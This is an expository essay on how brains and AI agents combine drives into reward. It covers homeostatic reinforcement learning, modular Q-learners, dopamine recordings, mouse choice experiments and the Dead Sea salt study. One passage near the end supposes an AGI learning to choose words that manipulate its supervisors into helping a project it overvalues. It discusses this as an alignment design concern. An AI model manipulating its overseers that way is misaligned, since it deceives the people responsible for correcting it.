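Food and water have been adding up neatly so far, at so many points per unit, but real needs have diminishing returns. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, derives the reward from the state of the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory. Each internal variable, such as hydration or temperature, has a set point. The "drive" in this theory is the body's overall distance from all its set points. This differs from an innate drive in Byrnes's sense, so "total need" is a clearer name for it here. In a simple version it is the ordinary straight-line distance:

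D = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

Here d₁ is how far the first variable is from its set point, d₂ is the same for the second, and so on. The reward for any event is how much it reduces D.

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, which makes its total need, D, equal to 5. Eating one unit of food lowers D to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Drinking one unit of water lowers it to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. Drinking gives the larger reward, as it should for an agent that is more thirsty than hungry. If the agent were equally hungry but not thirsty, the same unit of food would give a reward of 1, so thirst nearly halves the reward for eating. Eating past the set point raises D and gives a negative reward.

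An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the set points, so maximising this one number is enough to keep a whole body in balance. The theory also predicts some habits that nobody programmed. In simulations, an agent learned to start shivering when it heard a bell that came before the cold.

Thirst weakens the reward for food, so the two drives compete in a sense, but the reward function resolves that competition before the evaluator learns anything. The square root also keeps the total reward from splitting into one part for food and one for water. If D were d₁² + d₂², it would split, and each module could receive its own part. With the root, the reward for eating depends on how thirsty the agent is, so a food module that looks only at food will misjudge that reward.

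### The "multiple selves" experiments

The best-known evidence that competing modules can do better than one learner comes from *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022). Its simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. An agent could see the resource levels in the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. The internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four levels up.

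One kind of agent had a single deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, which received a homeostatic reward for all four needs together. The other kind, the modular agent, had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need, and chose the action with the highest total value across the four. Both kinds had about 1.09 million parameters and received the same inputs. The researchers tuned the settings for the single-network agent and then used the same settings for the modular agent.

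The first experiment varied how long the agents explored. Both began by moving at random and gradually shifted to following their values, over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better when this period was longer. The modular agent's performance hardly changed, and with one step of scheduled exploration it matched or beat the best single learners.

In the second experiment, the researchers fixed one of the four internal levels at 20 at step 15,000, a value the agents had never encountered. Across 50 runs, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single learners lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

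A fuller 2023 paper from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, reports the same pattern in various environments. The modular agents explored without outside prompting, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their needs balanced as the number of needs grew. Yoshida and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the homeostatic theory, single out the paper as being of outstanding interest.

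The modular agents' win is surprising because they added up the values of separate Q-learning modules, which Russell and Zimdars had warned against. The low discount factor helps explain the result. At 0.5, a reward five steps away counted for only about 3 percent of its size, and wrong assumptions about who will control later choices do little harm to an agent that barely looks ahead.

Much of the gain seems to come from exploration. When the food module dominates, it takes the agent to places the water module would never have chosen, and the water module learns from what happens there. Dulberg and colleagues describe one module's exploitation as exploration for another. Their first experiment is consistent with this, since the single learner closed most of the gap once it had enough time to explore. The 2023 paper attributes the modular agents' robustness partly to this built-in exploration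 and partly to a more efficient representation, because each network has less to keep track of.

If that is right, other sources of variety should help too, even without separate drives. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep several value functions for the same task. One such method, bootstrapped DQN, trains each value function on a different random sample of the agent's experience. This reduces interference between old and new tasks and makes it easier to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The value functions differ only in the experience they were trained on, and none represents a drive.

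Mahajan and Seymour found in their simulations that summed Q-learning modules performed best only with a hand-tuned schedule for reducing randomness, and they think Dulberg and colleagues' results show the same need. This doesn't fit well with the claim that such an agent explores well on its own. The two groups used different environments, so each could be right about its own.

The second experiment has a problem of its own, which is visible in the reward functions. The single learner's total need was

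D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while each module used the same formula with only its own need in it, which comes to d². Suppose one level is a single unit away from its set point and all the others are perfect. Correcting it earns a reward of 1 in either design. Now fix another level at 20, which is 15 away from its set point. Its fourth power is 50,625, and the square root of that is 225. For the single learner, correcting the same one-unit error now takes D from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. The module responsible still receives 1.

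So the disturbance made the single learner's reward for this correction about 450 times weaker and left the module's reward unchanged, and it's not surprising that the single learner coped less well. A fairer comparison, which the 2022 experiments didn't include, would be one network trained on the sum of the four modules' rewards. If that network also failed, the effect would come from separate learning, and if it coped, most of the effect would come from the square root.

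A single learner can succeed at this sort of task. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Laurençon and colleagues deliberately used one learner for a problem with two resources, in contrast to the Princeton group's "divide and conquer approach". Their agent learned where the resources were and kept itself in balance. They didn't test the two designs against each other, so we can't tell from this work which learns faster.

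The experiments are a reason to think that designers of brain-like AGI might choose modules, or that evolution might have favored them. They don't show that a mind with one evaluator must be bad at balancing needs. A curiosity drive could produce the exploration that the modules achieved without one, and Byrnes expects a young AGI to have such a drive anyway.

### What a single number can't express

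Some researchers object to representing reward as a single number. In 2021, David Silver and three colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising a reward could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" that a scalar, or single number, can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and that agents should keep several explicit rewards.

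Having many drives isn't enough to make a contest between them different from one evaluator, and some critics of scalar reward agree. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept that a homeostatic formula can combine any number of needs into one reward. They also accept that an agent whose priorities change with its circumstances can treat those circumstances as part of its situation. Their objection is about needs that act as limits. For example, body temperature has to stay within bounds, and once it does, there is nothing more to gain.

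The argument rests on a theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which lists five conditions that an agent's preferences must meet before any reward of the standard kind can represent them. One of these is independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. A limit on risk can break this rule. Imagine an animal that wants as much food as possible while keeping its chance of being caught at or below 10 percent:

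| Plan | Expected food | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 20% |
| Hedge | 3 | 8% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |
| Coin flip between meadow and burrow | 5 | 10% |
| Coin flip between hedge and burrow | 1.5 | 4% |

The meadow alone is too dangerous, so the animal prefers the hedge. If a coin flip decides between each of these options and the burrow, the meadow becomes acceptable and the preference reverses, with the meadow beating the hedge by 5 to 1.5. The animal's best policy is to visit the meadow half the time, at random. An agent that maximises the expected sum of a scalar reward never strictly needs to randomise, because one of its fixed policies is always at least as good.

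It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A penalty that rises steeply near the danger would keep an animal away from most lethal limits, and it would still be one number. The agent would end up at the hedge, where it would get less food, but that isn't an absurd outcome. A hard limit works more like a veto than a term in a sum, and an agent built from vetoes raises questions about consistency that go beyond reward.

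Hamidi and Deacon also count the Princeton results as evidence for keeping objectives apart. But the 2022 experiments scored every agent by a single number, its average total deviation from the set points, and the modular agents were better at learning to reduce it. This supports keeping rewards separate during training, but it can't show that a single number fails to express the goal.

Differences in patience are a stronger reason to keep drives separate, because additivity requires all of them to share a discount factor. Suppose an approval module uses 0.9 and a food module uses 0.5. At a dinner three steps from now, the agent can either eat the last portion, worth 10 to the food module, or offer it to the host, worth 6 to the approval module. Three steps ahead, eating it is worth 10 × 0.5³, or about 1.3, and offering it is worth 6 × 0.9³, or about 4.4, so the agent plans to offer it. At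 the table the values are 10 and 6, so the agent eats it instead.

To stick to its plan, the agent would have to count the food at only about 17 percent of its value when it sits down, because three steps have passed since it made the plan. Its reward for eating would then depend on its history as well as on what is in front of it. In 2023, Silviu Pitis proved more generally that combining objectives with different time preferences in a consistent way requires rewards that depend on the past. An evaluator trained on one ordinary reward with one fixed discount factor discounts both options at the same rate as they get further away, so discounting alone could never make it plan to share and then eat instead.

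## Does the animal brain use one value signal?

Since an animal's choices often can't reveal how many learners its brain has, neuroscientists look inside. They record which neurons respond to food, water or company, and they can switch some of those neurons on and see what the animal does next. Three accounts of how a brain handles its rewards make different predictions about what they should find:

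| Account | When the brain combines rewards | What recordings should show |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | Before learning | The signal that corrects the evaluator reflects the total reward, wherever it came from |
| One value function per reward | After learning, when the animal chooses | Different rewards have different correcting signals, and a total appears later |
| No values | Never | Activity favors one action over another, but nothing measures worth across all goods |

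Byrnes's model belongs in the top row because it has one evaluator for valence. But all the other Thought Assessors learn too, and each needs its own correcting signal. A brain built his way would therefore contain many teaching signals and still give each plan a single value. Finding several signals would refute him only if they train the predictor that scores plans.

### The common currency

Economists usually model people as placing every option on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* calls this a central axiom of economic models of choice and says that consistent choices mathematically require it. A brain that worked this way should contain a common currency, a measure of value that applies in the same way to a sandwich, a pleasant smell or ten dollars.

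In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled 13 brain-imaging studies to look for a common currency, a single scale on which the brain values different rewards. Their best candidate for where the brain represents it was low in the middle of the frontal lobes, where the ventromedial prefrontal cortex meets the orbitofrontal cortex. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency but summarises a good deal of support for it. Activity in these areas and in the striatum rises with the value people place on money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. When people traded money for a look at attractive faces, activity in one part of this frontal region tracked their exchange rate.

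Newer evidence is less clear. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive*, scanned ten people while they judged how much they wanted various objects, events and identities. They also judged pictures of food, once after about 18 hours without eating and once after a buffet. Both tasks seemed to involve the medial frontal areas that earlier studies had identified, but several formal tests for a shared pattern found no robust evidence of one. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a real overlap, so it does little to settle whether the brain uses one value signal.

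Even a clear overlap between the responses to food and money would not show that the same neurons respond to both. Each point in Chen and Wang's scans was a cube 3 millimeters on a side, which in the cortex holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. One group of cells in a cube could respond to food and another to money.

Recordings from single neurons avoid that problem. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes earlier experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, others tracked which juice the monkey chose, and others tracked the value of the chosen juice, regardless of its type. This last group looks most like a common currency, but a scale for comparing juices may not extend to sleep or friendship.

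It is less clear that animals need these neurons to choose. The main result of one study in rats is its title, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex does play a part in choice. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, experiments that damage or silence the area have given conflicting results, and researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. If several areas carry the signal, an animal might manage without one of them.

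Even if a common currency were undisputed, the brain could be computing it at the moment of choice by adding up values from separate learners. Brain scans taken during a choice therefore can't distinguish between the top two rows of the table, though a true common currency would rule out the bottom row.

### Choosing without values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv defended the view in the bottom row in 2021, arguing that the brain may not compute economic values by default, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. Part of their case is that a neuron's activity can track value without representing it. An experimenter infers what a juice is worth to a monkey from the monkey's choices, then looks for neurons whose activity rises with that value. But attention, arousal and readiness to move may also rise with it, so the activity may reflect one of those instead.

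They propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose an animal gives each action a strength, h, and chooses action a with probability proportional to e^h(a). With strengths of 2 and 1, it picks the stronger action 73 percent of the time. Strengths of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Whenever things turn out better than usual, the animal raises the strength of the action it just took. It ends up with sensible habits, but it can't work out from the strengths how much reward to expect from anything.

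If Hayden and Niv are right, the brain has no learned value function of the textbook kind. But that wouldn't make its drives competing modules, because judging an outcome "better than usual" already requires a single scale, and something has to place food, water and company on that scale before the animal can learn from them. Byrnes could also keep much of his account, because he already denies that valence estimates a sum of future rewards. A signal that only determines whether a thought persists would be close to Hayden and Niv's action strengths.

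Some choices may not need a common scale even for learning. Fruit flies normally prefer sugar to yeast, but they shift toward yeast when they lack protein. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, describe two dopamine neurons that help produce this shift. Protein deprivation makes the neurons more active, and they promote yeast eating through one branch and suppress sugar eating through another. This wiring can settle the choice between the two foods without calculating the value of either. But a separate circuit for every pair of drives would soon become unwieldy, since ten drives make 45 pairs. A common scale needs only one conversion per drive. Evolution could have favored a common scale for that reason, but this isn't evidence that it did.

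### What dopamine neurons teach

Dopamine is a candidate for the signal that trains the evaluator. Neurons in the midbrain release this chemical in the striatum and elsewhere, where it helps change the strength of connections. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* recounts the 1997 paper behind the standard theory. When a monkey received unexpected juice, its dopamine neurons fired more. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come. The TD error should behave the same way, which suggested that dopamine neurons broadcast one error to the whole learning system.

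In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues reported more varied dopamine activity in mice. The mice ran through a virtual maze past towers on the left and right, and earned water by turning to the side with more towers. During the run, some dopamine neurons responded to the towers, some to the mouse's position and others to its movements. Daw, who told The Transmitter "I was just so blinded," had expected the standard theory to explain the data easily.

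The team's explanation, published in 2024, keeps a single evaluator. It supposes that each dopamine neuron hears about only some features of the situation. For the simple evaluator in the cake example, whose score is a sum of weights on active concepts, the idea is easy to write down. If N neurons each follow one concept, neuron i reports

δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢxᵢ′ − wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the concept is active now, and xᵢ′ is 1 if it is active in the next thought. Summing over the neurons gives r + γV′ − V, the ordinary TD error.

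The fifth episode of the cake example shows how misleading single neurons could be. The agent ate in front of its critical friends when the weights were 2.56 for "cake" and −3.13 for "watched", and the error was −2.44. Two neurons could divide that error by concept, as in the Princeton team's model, or by drive, as two separate learners would:

| How the neurons divide the error | One neuron | The other neuron | Total |
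|---|---|---|---|
| By concept ("cake" and "watched") | −4.06 | +1.62 | −2.44 |
| By drive (sweetness and approval) | −0.94 | −1.50 | −2.44 |

When the neurons divide the error by concept, they respond in opposite directions even though the agent has one evaluator. If their dopamine mixes before reaching the connections that store the weights, both weights change by the same amount as before. When the neurons divide the error by drive, each neuron corrects its own learner.

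Changing the reward would show whether neurons follow concepts or drives. If the cake were one unit sweeter, the responses of both concept neurons would rise by half a unit. Among the drive neurons, only the sweetness neuron's response would rise, by a full unit. The maze experiment couldn't test this because water was the mice's only reward. Their dopamine neurons responded fairly uniformly to it, as the team's model predicts, but they might have done the same if they all belonged to a thirst module.

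The maze experiment offers some evidence that the varied signals are parts of an error signal and not just reactions to sights and movements. Neurons that responded to towers on one side responded more strongly when that side already had more towers and another one made success more likely. The Janelia neuroscientist Joshua Dudman objects that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain divides the error by type of reward. In their model, an animal learns a separate value function for each type, such as food or water, then weights each function by how much it currently needs that reward and adds them up. To look for signs of this, they reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw one of five pictures, three of which stood for different amounts of juice and two for different amounts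 of banana. It liked the largest amount of each best.

If every neuron carried the same error signal, the neurons that responded most to the best juice should also have responded most to the best banana. But the correlation between the two responses was slightly negative and close to zero, lower than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward. One neuron whose firing tracked the amount of juice even fell below its resting rate when the picture signaled the large helping of banana. However, all 19 neurons also responded to value as such, and most seemed to carry a mixture of food and juice errors, which is not what separate channels for each reward would produce. Millidge and colleagues describe their test as preliminary.

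Another difficulty is that the neurons responded to the pictures, before any food or juice arrived, so they might have been dividing the error by concept. Even in a monkey with one evaluator, a neuron that tracks "banana is coming" would respond differently from one that tracks "juice is coming." Millidge and colleagues found evidence against a preference for particular pictures, but that doesn't rule out a preference for concepts, since a concept like "banana" would cover both banana pictures.

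An experiment they cite comes closer to the test with the sweeter cake. Researchers put food or water directly into animals' stomachs, and separate groups of dopamine neurons became more active for each. This is good evidence that dopamine neurons distinguish between rewards, but weaker evidence about what trains the evaluator, because the neurons' activity rose slowly and in the standard theory the error signal is a brief burst.

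Other rats in their survey learned to press one lever for food and another for sugar. The researchers then let the rats eat their fill of one of the two. The next time the lever for that reward appeared, it triggered less dopamine release than the other lever, even before the rats had tasted the reward again. An evaluator that learned one fixed value for each lever couldn't adjust so quickly. Reward bases could, and so could an evaluator that takes hunger as an input, if it had already learned how hunger changes the value of food. Rats that craved salt for the first time in their lives are harder to explain with this second kind of evaluator.

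Some dopamine signals aren't about value in the ordinary sense. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from rats that expected a certain number of drops of a certain flavor. Dopamine neurons fired more when extra drops arrived, and also when the flavor changed. A surprise about flavor is of little use to a learner that tracks only total reward, but a Thought Assessor that predicts tastes would need this kind of correction. Byrnes's model can therefore accommodate the result without adding a second evaluator.

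How many learners dopamine trains also depends on how far it spreads. Millidge and colleagues report that the branches of one dopamine neuron cover on average 2.7 percent of the striatum on its side of the brain, and that dopamine is probably too weak to act more than about a thousandth of a millimeter from where it is released. Dopamine could therefore train separate learners in separate patches of striatum. Even a broad, unspecific projection might be enough, since the simulated network in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* learned from an error signal with many components sent through such a projection.

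All of this assumes that dopamine carries errors, which some researchers doubt. Dudman and his colleague Luke Coddington think it sets the speed of learning. Vijay Namboodiri thinks it signals that something meaningful has happened, which prompts the animal to look back for the cause. His team's model predicted dopamine release better than the classic theory in 11 experiments. Joe Paton's group repeated the tests and told The Transmitter that versions of the classic theory can explain most of the results. If Dudman or Namboodiri is right, we can't work out how many evaluators there are by counting dopamine signals.

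### A mouse between food and water

Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and drink. Later philosophers retold the problem with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested it in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

They limited the food and water of 15 mice and held each mouse's head still in front of two equally distant spouts, one for salted liquid food and the other for water. Every few seconds, the mouse smelled one of two odors. On two-thirds of trials, the odor meant that both spouts were available, and whichever one the mouse licked first released a tiny drop. On the other trials, a different odor meant that neither spout would release anything. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they wanted no more food or water.

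The mice chose food many times in a row, suddenly switched to water, stayed with water for a while and switched back. They did not fill up on one before turning to the other, choose at random, or serve whichever need was greater, which would have meant alternating regularly once the two needs were level. The lengths of the runs fitted a process in which each run had a 6.1 percent chance of ending at each choice. With those odds, the average run lasts about 16 choices, but half of all runs end within 11 and about one in 23 goes beyond 50.

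The mice's needs still influenced their choices. The researchers measured a mouse's thirst at each moment by how much more water it went on to collect before it was satisfied, and they measured hunger the same way. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly equal, it repeated its last choice more than 90 percent of the time. A simple agent with a homeostatic reward would behave differently if it always took the drop that reduced its total need the most.

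In seven of the mice, the researchers recorded from 1,536 sites at once across the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. They focused on the second before each odor, when the mouse couldn't know what was coming or when. About 20 percent of the neurons already carried information about which spout the mouse would choose next, and the neurons' combined activity predicted the choice accurately. The prediction was equally accurate after trials without a reward, so the neurons weren't just reflecting the last thing the mouse had tasted.

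To explain the switches, Richman and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of a particle that water molecules jostle about. In their model, the brain's current goal is like a ball on a surface with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow, while unrelated brain activity shakes the ball at random. In simplified form, the ball moves according to

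dx/dt = −a∇E(x) + b × noise

Here x is the ball's position, E(x) is the height of the surface and ∇E(x) is its slope. The constants a and b scale the slope and the noise. When the odor arrives, the mouse chooses food if the ball is in the food zone and water if it is in the water zone. Each drop makes the matching hollow a little shallower. The ball usually stays in its hollow, but occasionally a series of random jolts carries it over the ridge. The mouse would get stuck on one goal if there were too little noise and keep switching if there were too much.

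The researchers fitted three numbers to the mice's choices and then simulated all 22 sessions 128 times. The simulated mice had runs of choices and responses to need similar to those of the real mice. The model also predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs hadn't changed, and the real mice were. It predicted that the ball would often be near the ridge just before a switch, which should make the next choice harder to read from the neurons, and the recordings confirmed this.

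The team then created thirst artificially, using light to switch on thirst-sensing neurons for ten seconds at a time. The same stimulation sometimes made two hungry but not thirsty mice switch from food to water, and sometimes had no effect. After switching, the mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, also with two mice, the researchers removed the spouts and the odors. Activity across the brain still moved, on average, toward the pattern that came before choices of water, so thirst can shift the goal even when there is nothing to drink and no action to take.

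The experiment is strong evidence for unity of control, since the mice pursued one goal at a time and neurons in many regions reflected it. It is much weaker evidence about evaluators, because nothing in the model learns. A mouse with one evaluator could behave this way if the thought of food stayed in mind until a thought of water happened to come up and score higher. A mouse with two modules could too, because groups of neurons that inhibit each other can settle into one of two stable states and flip between them at random. Viewed coarsely, their activity would also look like a ball moving between two hollows.

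Before the odor, neural activity in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more information about the coming choice than activity in the cortex did. This fits a little awkwardly with Byrnes's view that the cortex is responsible for holding a plan in mind. But the recordings don't show where the goal starts, because the researchers found no region that triggered the switches and their probes reached only a small fraction of the brain.

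### Hunger and company

Those mice had both food and water available on every trial in which they could choose. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, varied what was available. They put a receptive female into a male's home cage for 20 minutes, with or without food present. They tested the 16 males when well fed, after 18 hours without food and after 48 hours without food. In other sessions the males were well fed, but the researchers used light to activate neurons that drive hunger.

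With food in the cage, hungrier males spent less time mating. Males ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and the more time a male spent mating, the less he ate. After she left, males ate more than they did in the same period when no female had visited, as if making up for the food they had missed.

With no food in the cage, males spent about the same time mating whether they were full, starved or under artificial hunger. The researchers had expected hunger to reduce mating even then, because a starving male might go looking for food. Hunger affected mating only when the male could eat instead, so it doesn't simply turn down the sex drive.

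A single evaluator would produce this result if hunger raised the score of plans to eat and left the score of plans to mate unchanged. Without food, no plan to eat scores high, so the animal mates. But the animal would also mate if a separate hunger module promoted eating only when that action was available, because a cage without food offers nothing to eat. The experiment is evidence against a simpler kind of competition, in which a strong drive suppresses the others whatever the circumstances.

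### Practising a song

Birdsong may be the clearest case in which one reward signal for everything would cause trouble. In Byrnes's example, a young songbird learns by trial and error, comparing its own attempts with a song it is trying to match. To shape the bird's vocal movements, a designer should make the reward higher when the song sounds better. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice is most useful when it sings badly. Rewarding good singing would give a beginner little reason to practise, while rewarding bad singing would teach the bird to sing badly.

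Byrnes proposes two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the vocal muscles receives more reward for better notes, while the part that controls how the bird spends its morning receives more reward for practice when the song is poor. He thinks evolution arrived at this arrangement and relies on a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

Recordings support the claim about the notes. Goldberg and colleagues found in 2016 that dopamine signals in songbirds track errors in the bird's own performance, although nobody gives it food or water for singing well. The claim that a separate signal makes the bird want to practise rests more on Byrnes's reasoning. A single reward for improvement might both train the notes and motivate practice. A bird whose song went from a quality of 2 to 5 would gain 3 points and lose them if it slipped back, so it couldn't gain overall by singing badly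 on purpose. Practice would be rewarding while the bird was improving and stop being rewarding once it had mastered the song.

Later recordings complicate the idea of fixed channels. The Transmitter describes 2023 work in which Goldberg's group offered water to male birds while a potential mate was responding to their song. The dopamine neurons no longer responded to the water or to the male's own singing, but did respond to the female's call. So the learning signal from these neurons can depend on what the bird is doing. That doesn't fit a model in which every reward always adds to the same total, though it could fit one in which courtship reduces the weight on water to nearly zero.

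The bird can still use a single value signal to decide what to do next, including whether to practise. The signal that trains its vocal muscles is specialised, like the systems for fine muscle control that Byrnes already excludes from his claim about valence.

Byrnes suggests that an AGI might need a similar division. Suppose an AGI's desire to invent a better solar cell is slightly too strong. If the same reward trains both its plans and its speech, it may learn to choose words that manipulate its supervisors into helping with the project. He would prefer to train the part that chooses words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication, which doesn't depend on progress on the solar cell. He says he has no specific plan for doing this. Engineers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to agree about dopamine, because software can send any error signal to any learner. They could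 give the AGI one reward for everything, one value function per drive, or the songbird's arrangement, regardless of which one animal brains use.

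## Do the innate drives keep a say once the evaluator is trained?

In Byrnes's model, the innate drives still influence decisions after the evaluator is trained, because the hardwired circuits of the Steering Subsystem can override the evaluator's guess about any thought. Without this override, an evaluator that had learned what food, sleep and company are worth could score every plan by itself, and the drives would matter only because they had trained it.

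### Accepting or overriding the guess

These circuits use the evaluator's guess when they have no direct evidence. In Byrnes's example, a cold person keeps climbing the stairs to get a sweater because the evaluator's guess is positive and the circuits use it. Once the sweater is on, the circuits detect the warmth and override the guess.

As long as the same thought stays in mind and the circuits accept the evaluator's guess, the evaluator doesn't change, because the guess and the result are the same number. An override produces an error, and the evaluator changes to reduce it. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2022, revised 2024), Byrnes applies the same idea to fear, which has its own predictors. The psychiatrist David Burns was afraid of heights in high school until a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear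 suddenly vanished, and afterward he loved working up high. Byrnes suggests that Burns's fear predictors kept giving the same output until a brainstem circuit shut the reaction down, and that the resulting error retrained them. He admits that this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

After enough experience, overrides that raise the valence should balance those that lower it, since any imbalance would keep changing the evaluator's estimates. So the drives may add little to its estimates in familiar situations. They matter more when the body enters a state that the evaluator has not been trained on.

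Byrnes doubts that real brains switch cleanly between accepting and overriding. He would bet that the circuits can also take something like a weighted average of the evaluator's guess, G, and their own calculation, H:

v = (1 − α)G + αH

Here v is the final valence. The circuits accept the guess when α is 0, override it when α is 1, and blend the two in between.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

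To test whether a drive can change a plan's score directly, researchers need a bodily state in which the animal has never learned anything. Salt deficiency is a good candidate. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang et al., 2009) points out that laboratory rats almost never experience it, because their food contains plenty of salt.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with three metal levers that came out of the walls, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water three times as salty as the ocean. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar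 lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more interested in levers in general.

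The rats did not taste the salty water again until later that day, when their faces showed mostly pleasure. Five days afterward, when their salt levels were back to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had enjoyed the salty water the last time they tasted it. This second reversal is weaker evidence than the first, because the rats had been free to drink a milder salt solution in the meantime and could have learned from it that salt was no longer so good.

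In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In several dopamine-related areas, Fos rose most when the rats were salt-deficient and the salt lever appeared. Deficiency without the lever had a smaller effect. The response therefore seems to depend on both what the rat expects and what its body needs.

### What could explain the reversal?

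A single stored value for the lever can't explain the result, because every experience behind that value was unpleasant. Ordinary planning from memory can't explain it either, because a rat that foresaw the salt would have remembered it only as disgusting.

Zhang and colleagues describe the change with a factor κ that represents the present state of the body. Leaving out later rewards, one version of their formula is

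value = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned. In the usual state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −3 stays at −3. If deficiency raised κ to 150, the logarithm would be about 5 and the value would become +2. Another version multiplies r by κ, but no positive κ can make a negative number positive that way.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain makes it. To raise the value of the salt lever without changing the value of the sugar lever, the brain has to know which lever predicts salt. They conclude that the brain predicts the taste separately from how good or bad the taste has been, and then values the predicted taste according to the body's current state.

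Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, gives a similar explanation using his own model. One Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt whenever the lever appears, whether or not the rat needs salt. The evaluator's guess is negative, but the Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good for a salt-deprived body, so it overrides the guess. A partial override would also explain the experiment. If the guess is −5 and the Steering Subsystem's own calculation is +8, any α above about 0.38 makes the final valence positive.

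Byrnes also gives an alternative explanation. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt, and some of their food must have tasted a little salty. Their evaluators could have learned from this that salt is good when the body needs it, and generalized this to the lever. The experiment would then show how well an evaluator can generalize, and the drive would have had no direct effect. Going from mildly salty food to a solution that had always disgusted the rats would be a big generalization, and Byrnes considers this explanation less likely.

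Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to salt-related cues when they became salt-deprived. This result makes an explanation based on elaborate reasoning less plausible, but it doesn't rule out Byrnes's rival hypothesis, because he places the evaluator in the striatum, which is outside the neocortex.

### Near and distant rewards

Other rats have failed a test that looks similar. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water would have quenched their thirst. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever.

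Byrnes suspects that the difference comes from the delay and the number of steps between the lever and the outcome. The salty water came as soon as the lever withdrew, about eight seconds after the lever had appeared. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In his view, predictions of bodily events such as tasting salt fade quickly with delays or extra steps, while the evaluator's guess can span much longer delays and more steps. The rats' thirst could then have little direct effect on the score for pressing the lever.

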